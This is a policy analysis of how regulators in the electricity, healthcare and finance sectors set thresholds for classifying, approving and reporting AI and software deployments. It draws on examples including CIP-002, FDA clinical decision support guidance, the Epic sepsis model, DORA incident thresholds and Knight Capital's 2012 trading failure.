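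A closed-loop system reads its sensors and acts on the equipment without waiting for a person, while an advisory system leaves the action to an operator. CIP-002 mostly does not distinguish between the two, apart from criteria for automatic switching and load shedding, because it was written to address what an attacker could do with a system.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight other agencies co-wrote, groups AI uses by their level in the Purdue model, a common way of dividing up industrial networks. Level 0 contains sensors and other field devices, and level 1 contains local controllers. Level 2 systems supervise one process, and level 3 systems supervise a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are business networks.

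In the agencies' examples, AI comes closest to closed-loop use at level 1, where some controllers run small, pre-trained models to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. At level 2, models warn operators of faults, and at level 3 they recommend decisions. The agencies say that predictive machine learning is typical of levels 0 to 3, while large language models usually work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the control network. That describes current practice. The levels show where software runs but not always how much influence it has, since a level 4 forecast can determine which power stations run the next day.

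For nuclear plants, the NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four notional levels of autonomy above level 0, where a plant uses no AI:

- Level 1, "insight": AI assists human decisions in ways that wouldn't affect the plant's safety, security or control.
- Level 2, "collaboration": AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out each one.
- Level 3, "operation": AI makes decisions and acts under human supervision.
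- Level 4, "fully autonomous": AI operates without relying on human intervention or oversight.

These levels are a planning tool and do not set approval requirements, so a plant would still have to evaluate a change under 10 CFR 50.59. They are better than the suppliers' criteria in one respect, because the step from level 1 to level 2 depends on whether the advice could affect safety. An AI adviser in a reactor control room is therefore at a different level from one in the purchasing department, even if both use the same model.

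### Three tools in one control room

The hypothetical balancing authority has more than 3,000 MW of generation, so its control centre is high impact. The table shows how the tests apply to its three tools. The NRC's levels apply only by analogy because none of the tools is in a nuclear plant.

| Test | Day-ahead forecast | Switching recommendations | Controller that acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
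| CIP-002 | Probably outside, as an error takes hours to matter | Probably high impact if operators act on it within minutes | High impact |
| Suppliers' criteria | Allowed | Allowed, if the operator decides | Allowed for machine learning, forbidden for generative AI |
| NRC level, by analogy | 1, while staff check it | 2 | 3 with supervision, 4 without |
| DOE-417 | Only after a reportable disturbance | The same | The same |

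The recommendation tool is the hardest to classify. If someone tampered with it during a storm and an operator followed its advice, a line could trip within 15 minutes. A utility might argue that the tool can't harm the grid because an operator has to act on its advice, but NERC's guidance on the current standard includes "situational awareness" among the reliability services, so providing only information doesn't exempt a system. The utility should ask whether an operator in that storm would have the time and data to notice bad advice.

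The controller is easier to classify, but the suppliers' criteria treat it in opposite ways depending on how it works internally. The effect on customers depends instead on how much it can disconnect and whether anything independent can stop it.

### When operators stop checking the forecast

The AI's demand forecast looks harmless because a planner checks it every afternoon against her own estimate. If it seems too low, she has time to start another power plant. After two years of good forecasts, her employer reassigns her, and the scheduling software uses the AI's forecast directly.

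In a hypothetical case, two data centres open, and the forecasting model's training data contains no demand like theirs. The model predicts a peak of 3,300 MW, and the scheduling software schedules 3,500 MW of generation. Demand reaches 3,700 MW. The idle plants need eight hours to start and the neighbouring regions have no power to sell, so the balancing authority has to cut off customers using 200 MW. Under DOE-417, it must report this within an hour.

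The software is the same as it was two years earlier, but nobody now reviews its output before it affects the grid. It could still fall outside CIP-002, because the forecast error occurred the previous afternoon, many hours before anyone lost power, and doesn't meet the standard's 15-minute test.

CISA and its partners warn that AI models drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from their training data. They also warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and lose the skills they need to run equipment without it.

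The suppliers' briefing contains a fictional case much like this one. An operator called Jim sets the limit for an electric-vehicle charging station on the advice of his AI assistant, which relies on a day-ahead forecast. The forecast is wrong, the chargers draw too much power, and the local line overloads and disconnects. The forecast comes from an ordinary machine-learning model, the kind that the criteria allow to act alone. The investigators conclude that a check against real-time grid data would have warned Jim sooner.

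Utilities therefore need a trigger that depends on the staff as well as the software. They could test planners by slipping a plainly wrong forecast into a training exercise. If most planners accept it, the utility should classify the tool as though it set the schedule itself. This test is better than measuring how often planners reject forecasts, since a low rejection rate may only mean that the forecasts are good. NERC already requires utilities to review their CIP-002 classifications at least every 15 months, and they could run the exercise at the same time.

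### What operators have said about authority to act

Public accounts of AI on the grid in 2025 and 2026 are often vague about what the system may do without a person.

| System | Reported use | Publicly stated authority |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch agent in Xinchang, China (June 2026) | Halted hydropower units and switched lines | Issued the commands itself; the report mentions no human approval |
| "Qihang" in Jiaxing, China (July 2025) | Helped a dispatcher deal with a tripped line | Supports the dispatcher's decisions |
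| AI in the Californian grid operator's outage system | Helps staff review outage information | Informs; no stated control over electricity |
| Machine learning at ERCOT, Texas (August 2025) | Possible support for real-time operations | Would provide insights and recommendations |

The last entry may not be an adoption. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, says that such systems "can assist" its operators in critical moments, which could describe either a tool in daily use or one that ERCOT has not bought.

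The Xinchang agent has by far the most authority of the four, yet an identical agent in the United States could easily fall below the thresholds. The Xinchang agent switched lines at 10 and 35 kV, while CIP-002 covers the bulk electric system, which consists mostly of equipment at 100 kV and above. Local distribution companies are subject to the standard only if they own certain equipment, such as automatic schemes that can shed at least 300 MW. An American distribution company could let the agent switch its lines unsupervised without assigning it a CIP-002 category, and the Department of Energy might first learn of it after 50,000 customers had lost power for an hour.

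## Thresholds in healthcare

Thresholds in healthcare depend first on the purpose for which the manufacturer sells the software, whereas those in electricity depend mostly on the equipment a system could affect. If the purpose is medical, the software is usually a medical device. Its manufacturer may need authorisation before selling it and again before some updates, and must report deaths and serious injuries. None of these duties apply to software that isn't a device, however many patients it affects.

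### When software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device, including certain tools that advise doctors and nurses. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, interprets the four criteria that an advisory tool must meet to be excluded:

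- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

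If the ten hospitals with the AI triage tool were American, the tool would probably count as a device. It may pass the first criterion, because the FDA doesn't generally regard routine vital signs taken at separate visits as a pattern. But it fails the fourth, because a triage nurse with a full waiting room has very little time, and the FDA considers professionals making critical, time-sensitive decisions unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning.

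Small differences in timing or data can change the answer, as pairs of examples in the guidance show.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA would regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Summarising a radiologist's findings and suggesting a diagnosis from guidelines | Analysing the image to produce the findings |
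| Recommending a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommending one for acute back pain after an injury |

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a tool that gave only one recommendation failed the third criterion. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the older conditions had no clear basis in the statute and held back useful software. The National Law Review notes that the FDA made the change without seeking public comment.

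The fourth criterion depends heavily on what the manufacturer discloses. One of the FDA's examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It is a device because doctors can't see which information it used, whether the training data resemble their own patients, or what influenced a particular suggestion. The manufacturer could move the software out of the device category by explaining it better, without making it more accurate. Software can also meet the criterion even if doctors don't check its advice, as long as they are able to.

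The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose, but has no similar exclusion for advice that a doctor can review. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default, in class IIb if a resulting decision could cause serious deterioration or require surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most medical device software will therefore be in class IIa or higher, according to *SaMD classification*, a guide by the software vendor Greenlight Guru. An outside body must assess devices in these classes, and this requirement also makes most medical AI high-risk under the AI Act. A wrong triage ranking can cause death, so the tool in the ten hospitals could be in class III, which also includes pacemakers.

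### The international matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, offers a finer scale. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) categorizes software by how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's output is to the decision. Category IV has the highest impact.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
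|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious condition, accuracy still matters a great deal, but there is normally time to notice a mistake. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment.

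Output "treats or diagnoses" if someone will use it for immediate or near-term action. It "drives" management if it aids a diagnosis, sorts patients by urgency or identifies early signs of disease, and it "informs" management if it only offers options or background.

On these definitions, three common hospital tools would be classified as follows:

- **A sepsis alert** warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The condition is critical and the tool looks for early signs, so it belongs in category III.
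- **An imaging triage tool** moves scans with a suspected stroke to the top of the radiologist's queue. It is also in category III. If it distinguished a clot from a bleed so that doctors could choose the treatment, it would be in category IV, as in one of IMDRF's own examples.
- **A note-taking assistant** that only records a consultation has no medical purpose and falls outside the matrix. If it also listed treatment options, it would inform management and be in category I, or in category II if its maker intended it for critical conditions too.

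Software for several conditions takes the highest category that applies, even if most of its users have minor complaints.

The boundaries still leave room for disagreement. IMDRF puts an app that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients in category II because the treatment isn't normally time-critical. The FDA classifies a nearly identical app as a device, partly because it supports time-critical decisions. IMDRF also advises treating a serious condition as critical if patients use the software without a specialist's support, which would move the app to category III for someone managing diabetes alone.

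The matrix also does not account for how well the software works. IMDRF acknowledges that safety depends on the clinical evidence and on whether users can spot errors, but neither affects the category. A sepsis alert that detects nine cases in ten is in the same category as one that detects three in ten. This is sensible if the category only determines how closely a regulator should look, but a hospital can't assume that category I software is safe. IMDRF says that the matrix is not a regulatory classification. Its later document on software risk (IMDRF, 2025) adds examples that link specific software features to specific hazards.

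### Changes to authorised software

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The manufacturer makes and documents this judgement itself, much as a nuclear operator does for plant changes. A security patch rarely needs a submission, but retraining a sepsis model could need one because it may change which patients trigger an alert.

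*From model failure to system harm*, a review of healthcare AI safety, cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9 percent of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received a software-version update. If each retraining required a new submission, manufacturers would have a reason to leave an outdated model in use.

A predetermined change control plan deals with this problem by having the FDA review future changes in advance. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022. In a plan for AI software, the manufacturer describes the intended modifications, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new submission.

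For example, the triage tool's vendor might plan to retrain it every quarter on data from new hospitals. The plan could require each version to rank at least 90 percent of sepsis patients as urgent in a fixed test set, and to do no worse than the last version for any age group. The March update, which ranked sepsis patients too low, should have failed that test before reaching a hospital. The vendor would need to make a new submission to extend the tool to children, unless the plan already covered that.

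Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and documented them in the original assessment.

A change control plan is a better model for infrastructure than reviewing every update afresh, because the parties agree on the test before anyone has an interest in passing a particular version. But it covers only changes the manufacturer makes, so it wouldn't apply if a hospital raised the score needed to trigger an alert.

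### Deadlines for reporting deaths, injuries and malfunctions

Once a device is in use, the law requires reports of some harmful events and some near misses. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes what manufacturers must report in the US, including malfunctions that hurt nobody. The table adds the reporting duties of US hospitals and of manufacturers in the EU.

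| Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to; a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 calendar days |
| US manufacturer | A reportable event that needs remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
| US hospital | A death, reported to the FDA and the manufacturer; a serious injury, reported to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
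| EU manufacturer | A serious public health threat | 2 days |
| EU manufacturer | A death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health | 10 days |
| EU manufacturer | Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The malfunction trigger is the closest equivalent to a hazard report in any of the four sectors. If the triage tool crashed during a quiet night and delayed nobody, the manufacturer might still have to report the malfunction, because a crash on a busy night could kill someone. But American hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, and reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, so the manufacturer may never hear about the crash.

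All of these deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of the event. A sudden failure is easy to notice, but a model that misses patients may give no sign that anything is wrong.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the model, and the FDA had not authorised it.

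The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 of the stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33 percent. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. About seven of every eight flagged stays did not involve sepsis.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. One hospital's results also can't establish how the model performed elsewhere. But if safety depended on tuning, hundreds of hospitals had to do it properly, and no authority was checking whether they did.

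Epic released a revised version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. In guidance issued the same year, the FDA said that software that detects sepsis and alerts staff is a device, and its 2026 guidance keeps that position. In 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from Prenosis. The developer of a new sepsis alert would therefore find it much harder to avoid the device rules today.

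Device status alone might not have exposed the Michigan results. A doctor who noticed one missed case could reasonably have attributed it to bad luck, since no sepsis model catches everyone. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells a patient they have an 80 percent chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell whether the device malfunctioned. But if it gives the same 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated, which reports about individual patients would not reveal.

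### What adverse event reports miss

Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's main database of adverse events and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63 percent. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent, but this conflicts with its own table, in which the four largest product types account for 82 percent. Either way, the database contains very little about most AI devices.

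The reports that do exist are often incomplete or misleading:

- Every report lacked the location of the event, 73 percent didn't say whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32 percent had no date. Reports on medical devices in general had fewer gaps.
- Manufacturers classified 91 percent of the events as malfunctions, but many of those for the glucose monitor were user errors, such as using an expired test strip.
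- The database recorded two deaths, and in both cases the report itself indicated no link to the device.
- One heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

A small number of reports doesn't mean a device is safe. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. Without knowing how often hospitals use each device, researchers can't calculate a rate of reported problems or say which device is safer.

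*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. The researchers found no adverse event report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries for 826 of the devices, but these included 22 of the 43 that were recalled. The search may have missed some reports because it relied on device and manufacturer names, but such reports and notices seem to be a poor guide to which AI devices will need a recall.

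Evidence from before a device's release may be more informative. Manufacturers recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. After adjusting for other factors, Ren and colleagues were much less certain that missing information on clinical studies raises the risk of recall, and their range of plausible estimates included no effect. Problems with how people used the device were more strongly associated with recall, although the range for these problems also narrowly included no effect.

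*From model failure to system harm* cites a study with different figures for harm. Of 266 reports on devices with machine learning, 16 percent described actual harm and 4 percent described near misses. These figures have the same basic limitation because, according to the review, such reports can't show how often harm occurs.

Under-reporting has several causes. Doctors who find a triage tool useless may ignore it, as Babic and colleagues point out, and few would think to file a malfunction report. Errors that affect one group more than another show up only in statistics. The reports that do exist are hard to find because the naming system for devices has no codes for AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

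Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant new training data, new conditions of use and changes in performance. For the Epic model, a quarterly count of sepsis cases and alerts at each hospital would have been more useful than 1,709 individual reports. Hospitals would have to supply the figures, since the manufacturer can't know which patients turned out to have sepsis.

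### Chatbots and note-taking tools

Some of the most widely used AI in healthcare produces no device reports because it isn't legally a device. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT questions about health and wellness. The FDA says that software that gives medical recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, though it doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk products. But the definition depends on intended use, and OpenAI says that even its dedicated health service is intended to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment.

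Opponents of regulating chatbots as medical devices can argue that a general-purpose model resembles a search engine or a medical encyclopaedia, which people also consult about chest pain. They can add that its developer can't test every medical question, and that reviewing each new version could deprive people without a doctor of useful advice. The FDA has been moving towards lighter regulation. In January 2026 it also relaxed its policy on wellness products that measure blood pressure or blood glucose and withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

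A chatbot is less like an encyclopaedia when it asks about a person's symptoms and recommends what to do that night. A symptom checker that gave the same advice would be a medical device if its maker sold it for that purpose. A disclaimer doesn't change what happens if the advice is wrong. It is more reasonable to exempt the general model and regulate products that a company builds or promotes for personal medical advice, regardless of any disclaimer about diagnosis in their terms of service.

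A narrower dispute is whether note-taking assistants, which listen to a consultation and draft the record for the doctor to approve, are medical devices. FDA slides on the 2026 guidance list administrative support and electronic patient records among the software functions that the statute excludes. The guidance itself includes patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the outputs that do not necessarily make software a device. NHS England took a stricter view in 2025, advising that tools that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to be medical devices.

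The American approach works if doctors read each draft carefully. A doctor tired after thirty appointments may approve a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy, and another doctor may rely on it months later. If the patient then died from an allergic reaction, nobody would have to send the FDA a device report about the AI assistant that drafted the note, because the assistant isn't a device. A hospital could still record which assistant and version drafted each note, and have a second person compare a sample of notes with the recordings every month. That would show how often the assistant leaves out allergies and whether doctors notice.

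## Thresholds in finance

Banks and stock exchanges seldom injure anyone, so financial regulators mostly count things other than injuries, such as clients who can't use their accounts, hours of downtime and money lost. They also count harm to the firm itself. The reporting rules for medical devices, by contrast, are mainly about patients who died or could have died.

A failure at one financial firm can spread to others because financial firms owe each other money. If a bank can't make its payments, banks that were expecting the money may be unable to make theirs. Depositors who hear about it may then withdraw their savings from healthy banks. Unlike blackouts, which also spread, financial failures can spread because people are afraid of them.

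The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) lists three things that AI can threaten: firms' "safety and soundness", fairness to consumers and financial stability. "Safety" here means that a firm is unlikely to fail, so a central bank and a health ministry could both call a deployment safety-relevant and mean quite different things.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes disruption of critical infrastructure and harm to property as well as injury. A shared register could cover the same range if each entry recorded whether a failure would mainly hurt people, the firm or the market. This distinction matters because rules often protect only one of the three. The EU AI Act's credit-scoring entry, for example, protects borrowers.

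### What makes an incident major

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms to report major incidents involving their information and communications technology (ICT), whether or not it includes AI. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds for classifying an incident as major.

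The incident must first affect critical services. It meets this condition if it affects ICT that supports a "critical or important function", which is roughly one whose disruption would materially impair the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. It also meets the condition if it affects a financial service that requires authorisation or that authorities supervise, or if someone maliciously breaks into the firm's systems. Almost anything a bank does for its clients is a supervised service, so this condition excludes little apart from internal tools.

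An incident that affects critical services is major if it meets at least two of the six thresholds below. A malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses is major even if it doesn't meet a second threshold.

| Criterion | Any of these meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service; more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved in the service; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; any client or counterpart that the firm has identified as especially relevant |
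| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients or counterparts; actual or likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; actual or likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours; more than 2 hours of downtime in ICT services that support critical or important functions |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more member states |
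| Data losses | Damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements; a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses |
| Cost | More than €100,000 in actual or likely costs and losses |

Some of these thresholds are much easier to meet than others. One newspaper article is enough to meet the reputation threshold. The cost threshold is €100,000 for every firm, and it includes overtime, legal advice, lost revenue and compensation, so a large bank could exceed it in a morning.

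### Twelve banks and one supplier

Suppose twelve banks in one EU country have 200,000 clients each and rent the same fraud-detection model. After an update by the supplier, the model misclassifies ordinary card payments as fraud and blocks 9,000 clients at each bank. That is 4.5 percent of each bank's clients, below both the 10 percent threshold and the 100,000-client threshold. Across the twelve banks, the model has blocked 108,000 people, assuming that nobody banks with more than one of them.

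Whether any bank must report this depends on the other thresholds. Suppose the banks lift the blocks after 90 minutes, the incident costs each bank €30,000, and the press does not report it. Dozens of clients complain to each bank, which meets the reputation threshold. If the blocked payments are less than 10 percent of the day's transactions, that is the only threshold met, and the incident is not major at any of the twelve banks.

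If the blocks lasted three hours, all twelve banks might have to report. The European Commission counts downtime from the moment a service is partially unavailable to clients, so the duration threshold could apply as well. Compensation could also make a failure reportable, because paying each blocked client €12 would cost a bank €108,000, which exceeds the cost threshold. A bank that compensates its clients may therefore have to report a failure that a bank paying no compensation would not have to report.

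If a single bank had served all 2.4 million clients, the same number of people would have lost access to their money, but the bank would have had a major incident after 90 minutes. The 108,000 clients affected would have exceeded the absolute threshold, and the complaints would have met the second threshold.

DORA's classification rules add up smaller incidents within one firm. Recurring incidents count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Firms must check for this every month, though the smallest firms and some other categories are exempt. If the model blocked a different 9,000 clients at one bank in March, May and July, the total would be 27,000, or 13.5 percent of the bank's clients. With the complaints, the three incidents would count as one major incident. The regulation doesn't specify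 what happens if the model blocks the same 9,000 people each time.

The classification rules do not add up incidents across firms. The European Commission wants the reports to help prevent contagion across the financial sector, but supervisors can only connect incidents they hear about, and in the 90-minute case they might not hear about any.

Shared suppliers are common enough for this gap to matter. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76 percent of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, though using a model to draft emails is very different from using it to block payments. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that vendors often change their products at short notice, which could create correlated risks. Members also thought failures could be correlated even between firms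 with different underlying models.

A better rule would require the supplier to notify the financial authority when a fault reaches more than one firm. The supplier knows who received the update, but only the banks know which blocks were wrong, so each bank would report how many of its clients were affected. The authority could apply the 100,000-client threshold to the total. Suppliers of popular software would send many trivial notices, so the rule should probably cover only models that can block, pay or trade without a person's approval.

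### Changes to banks' capital models

DORA's thresholds apply after something has gone wrong. The EU's rules on banks' internal models apply before a change takes effect.

Banks must finance part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own models to estimate how risky its loans are. Loans that look safer need less capital, so a bank gains from a model that underestimates risk.

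Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 529/2014, as adopted in 2014, a bank needs prior approval to change a credit-risk model if the change reduces the bank's total risk-weighted exposures by at least 1.5 percent, or reduces those for the loans the model covers by at least 15 percent. Risk-weighted exposures are the risk-adjusted loan amounts from which a bank calculates its capital requirement. The regulation also lists kinds of change that need approval whatever the percentage.

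For example, a bank with €40 billion of risk-weighted exposures might use machine learning to assess its small-business loans, which account for €3 billion. If the new model lowers the €3 billion to €2.6 billion, the reduction is 13.3 percent for those loans and 1 percent overall, so neither percentage test requires approval. If it lowers the figure to €2.5 billion, the reduction for those loans is 16.7 percent, and the bank must wait for approval. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, the larger reduction would free €40 million of capital.

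A major advantage of this test is that the bank can calculate the result before the new model goes live, by running both models on the same loans. A dam owner can't do the same for floods that haven't happened.

But the percentage measures how much the capital requirement would fall, not whether the new model is right. A model that wrongly rates thousands of sound businesses as risky would raise the requirement, so neither percentage test would catch it, even if the businesses lost their loans. The tests also don't cover models that don't affect the capital requirement, such as the twelve banks' fraud detector.

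### Ranking models by materiality

Model risk guidance covers a much wider range of models. In the United States, the main text was a 2011 letter called SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

Under the new guidance, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. The bank can measure it by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help it meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks generally rank higher. A model that predicts queues at branches would rank low on both exposure and purpose. A model that screens payments for money laundering would rank high on purpose even if it stopped only a few payments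 a day.

A bank may only need to identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models need more rigorous oversight. The bank also considers each model's inherent risk, which increases with its complexity and the assumptions behind it. There are no percentages or fixed tiers, so two banks could rank the same model differently, and sometimes should, because they may rely on it to different degrees.

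The guidance doesn't set enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. It mainly applies to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which would probably exclude most banks with only 200,000 clients. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on how examiners should assess credit-scoring models.

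The guidance's most important exclusion for advanced AI is in a footnote, which leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", though the regulators still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for them. There is a reasonable argument for excluding them. Traditional validation examines how a model turns inputs into outputs, and according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from British firms said this approach wouldn't be sustainable in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

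Even so, the exclusion could remove a large share of banks' AI from the ranking. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) states that generative AI made up 56 percent of the AI systems that UK firms reported in 2026. If American banks are similar, they have the least specific guidance for the systems they understand least. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes broader international recommendations, published in October, that firms assess the materiality and risks of AI uses from the start. The recommendations also discuss agents explicitly.

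Under the American guidance, banks should consider their models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions and fail at once. A bank that does this could find that its fraud and credit models both rely on one supplier's data, but it wouldn't learn whether other banks rely on that data too.

### Knight Capital's software release

Deploying a system is not in itself a reportable event under DORA or the American guidance. The strongest case for making it reportable does not involve AI.

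Knight Capital was a large American trading firm whose software split up customers' orders and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. According to a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission order, a technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and no second person checked. That server still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on.

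When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started sending orders without detecting that it had already filled them. Over 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old function as well. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and needed emergency funding from investors within days.

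Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. If someone had, the episode would have been a near miss that few people outside the firm ever heard about.

Under DORA's thresholds, Knight's trading failure would have been a major incident because of its cost and the media coverage, but the classification would have come after the trades. The current American guidance might not have covered the software, since its definition of a model excludes rule-based software that doesn't apply statistical, economic or financial theories. The rail industry's questions about monitoring and reversibility would have been more useful, because Knight's staff found out during trading that they couldn't safely go back to the old code.

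The same questions would apply to an AI agent that places orders, both before its release and before the release of each later version. This is because it can trade without human involvement, as Knight's conventional software could. A register should also record when a system first handles live orders. Knight began installing its software several days before that point, and the faulty server did no damage until the market opened.

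### Counting adoption before an incident

Financial authorities also monitor the spread of AI as a possible source of instability, whether or not anything has failed. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on a survey of the national authorities whose work the Board coordinates. The survey received 28 responses, 27 from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one from an international organisation. The table gives some of the indicators the Board's report suggests and the main gaps.

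| What authorities want to know | Possible indicators | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| How widely firms use AI | Inventories of AI uses by activity, type and importance; share of firms using AI; patents and job advertisements | Definitions of AI differ; fewer than half of respondents collect data every year, and none does so more often |
| Dependence on suppliers | Share of AI applications from third parties; number of critical services that rely on one supplier | Authorities rely on firms' own views of what is critical; little evidence that anyone examines in depth whether firms could replace a supplier |
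| Markets moving together | Number of firms using each popular model or dataset; how autonomous trading and credit models are | No direct measures exist |
| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks; incidents inside firms and at their suppliers | General incident data may not identify the role of AI |
| Weak models and governance | AI's share of firms' model inventories; problems that supervisors find; extent of automated decisions | No well-developed way to identify systems whose behaviour departs from what their users intended |

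The patents and job advertisements are easy to collect, but they are only indirect evidence of deployment. A bank can file dozens of AI patents without using any of the inventions. Inventories are better evidence, though their accuracy depends on firms answering consistently. The Financial Stability Board found that some firms call a supplier's model "internally developed" once they have modified it, while others still call it a third-party model. If six of the twelve banks had modified the fraud model and called it their own, a survey would show only six banks depending on the supplier.

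Correlated behaviour in markets is the hardest thing to measure. The Board mentions a working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao compared trading with outages of ChatGPT. They found robust associations between the outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors were relying on the chatbot, but it can't show whether they would all sell at once in a crisis.

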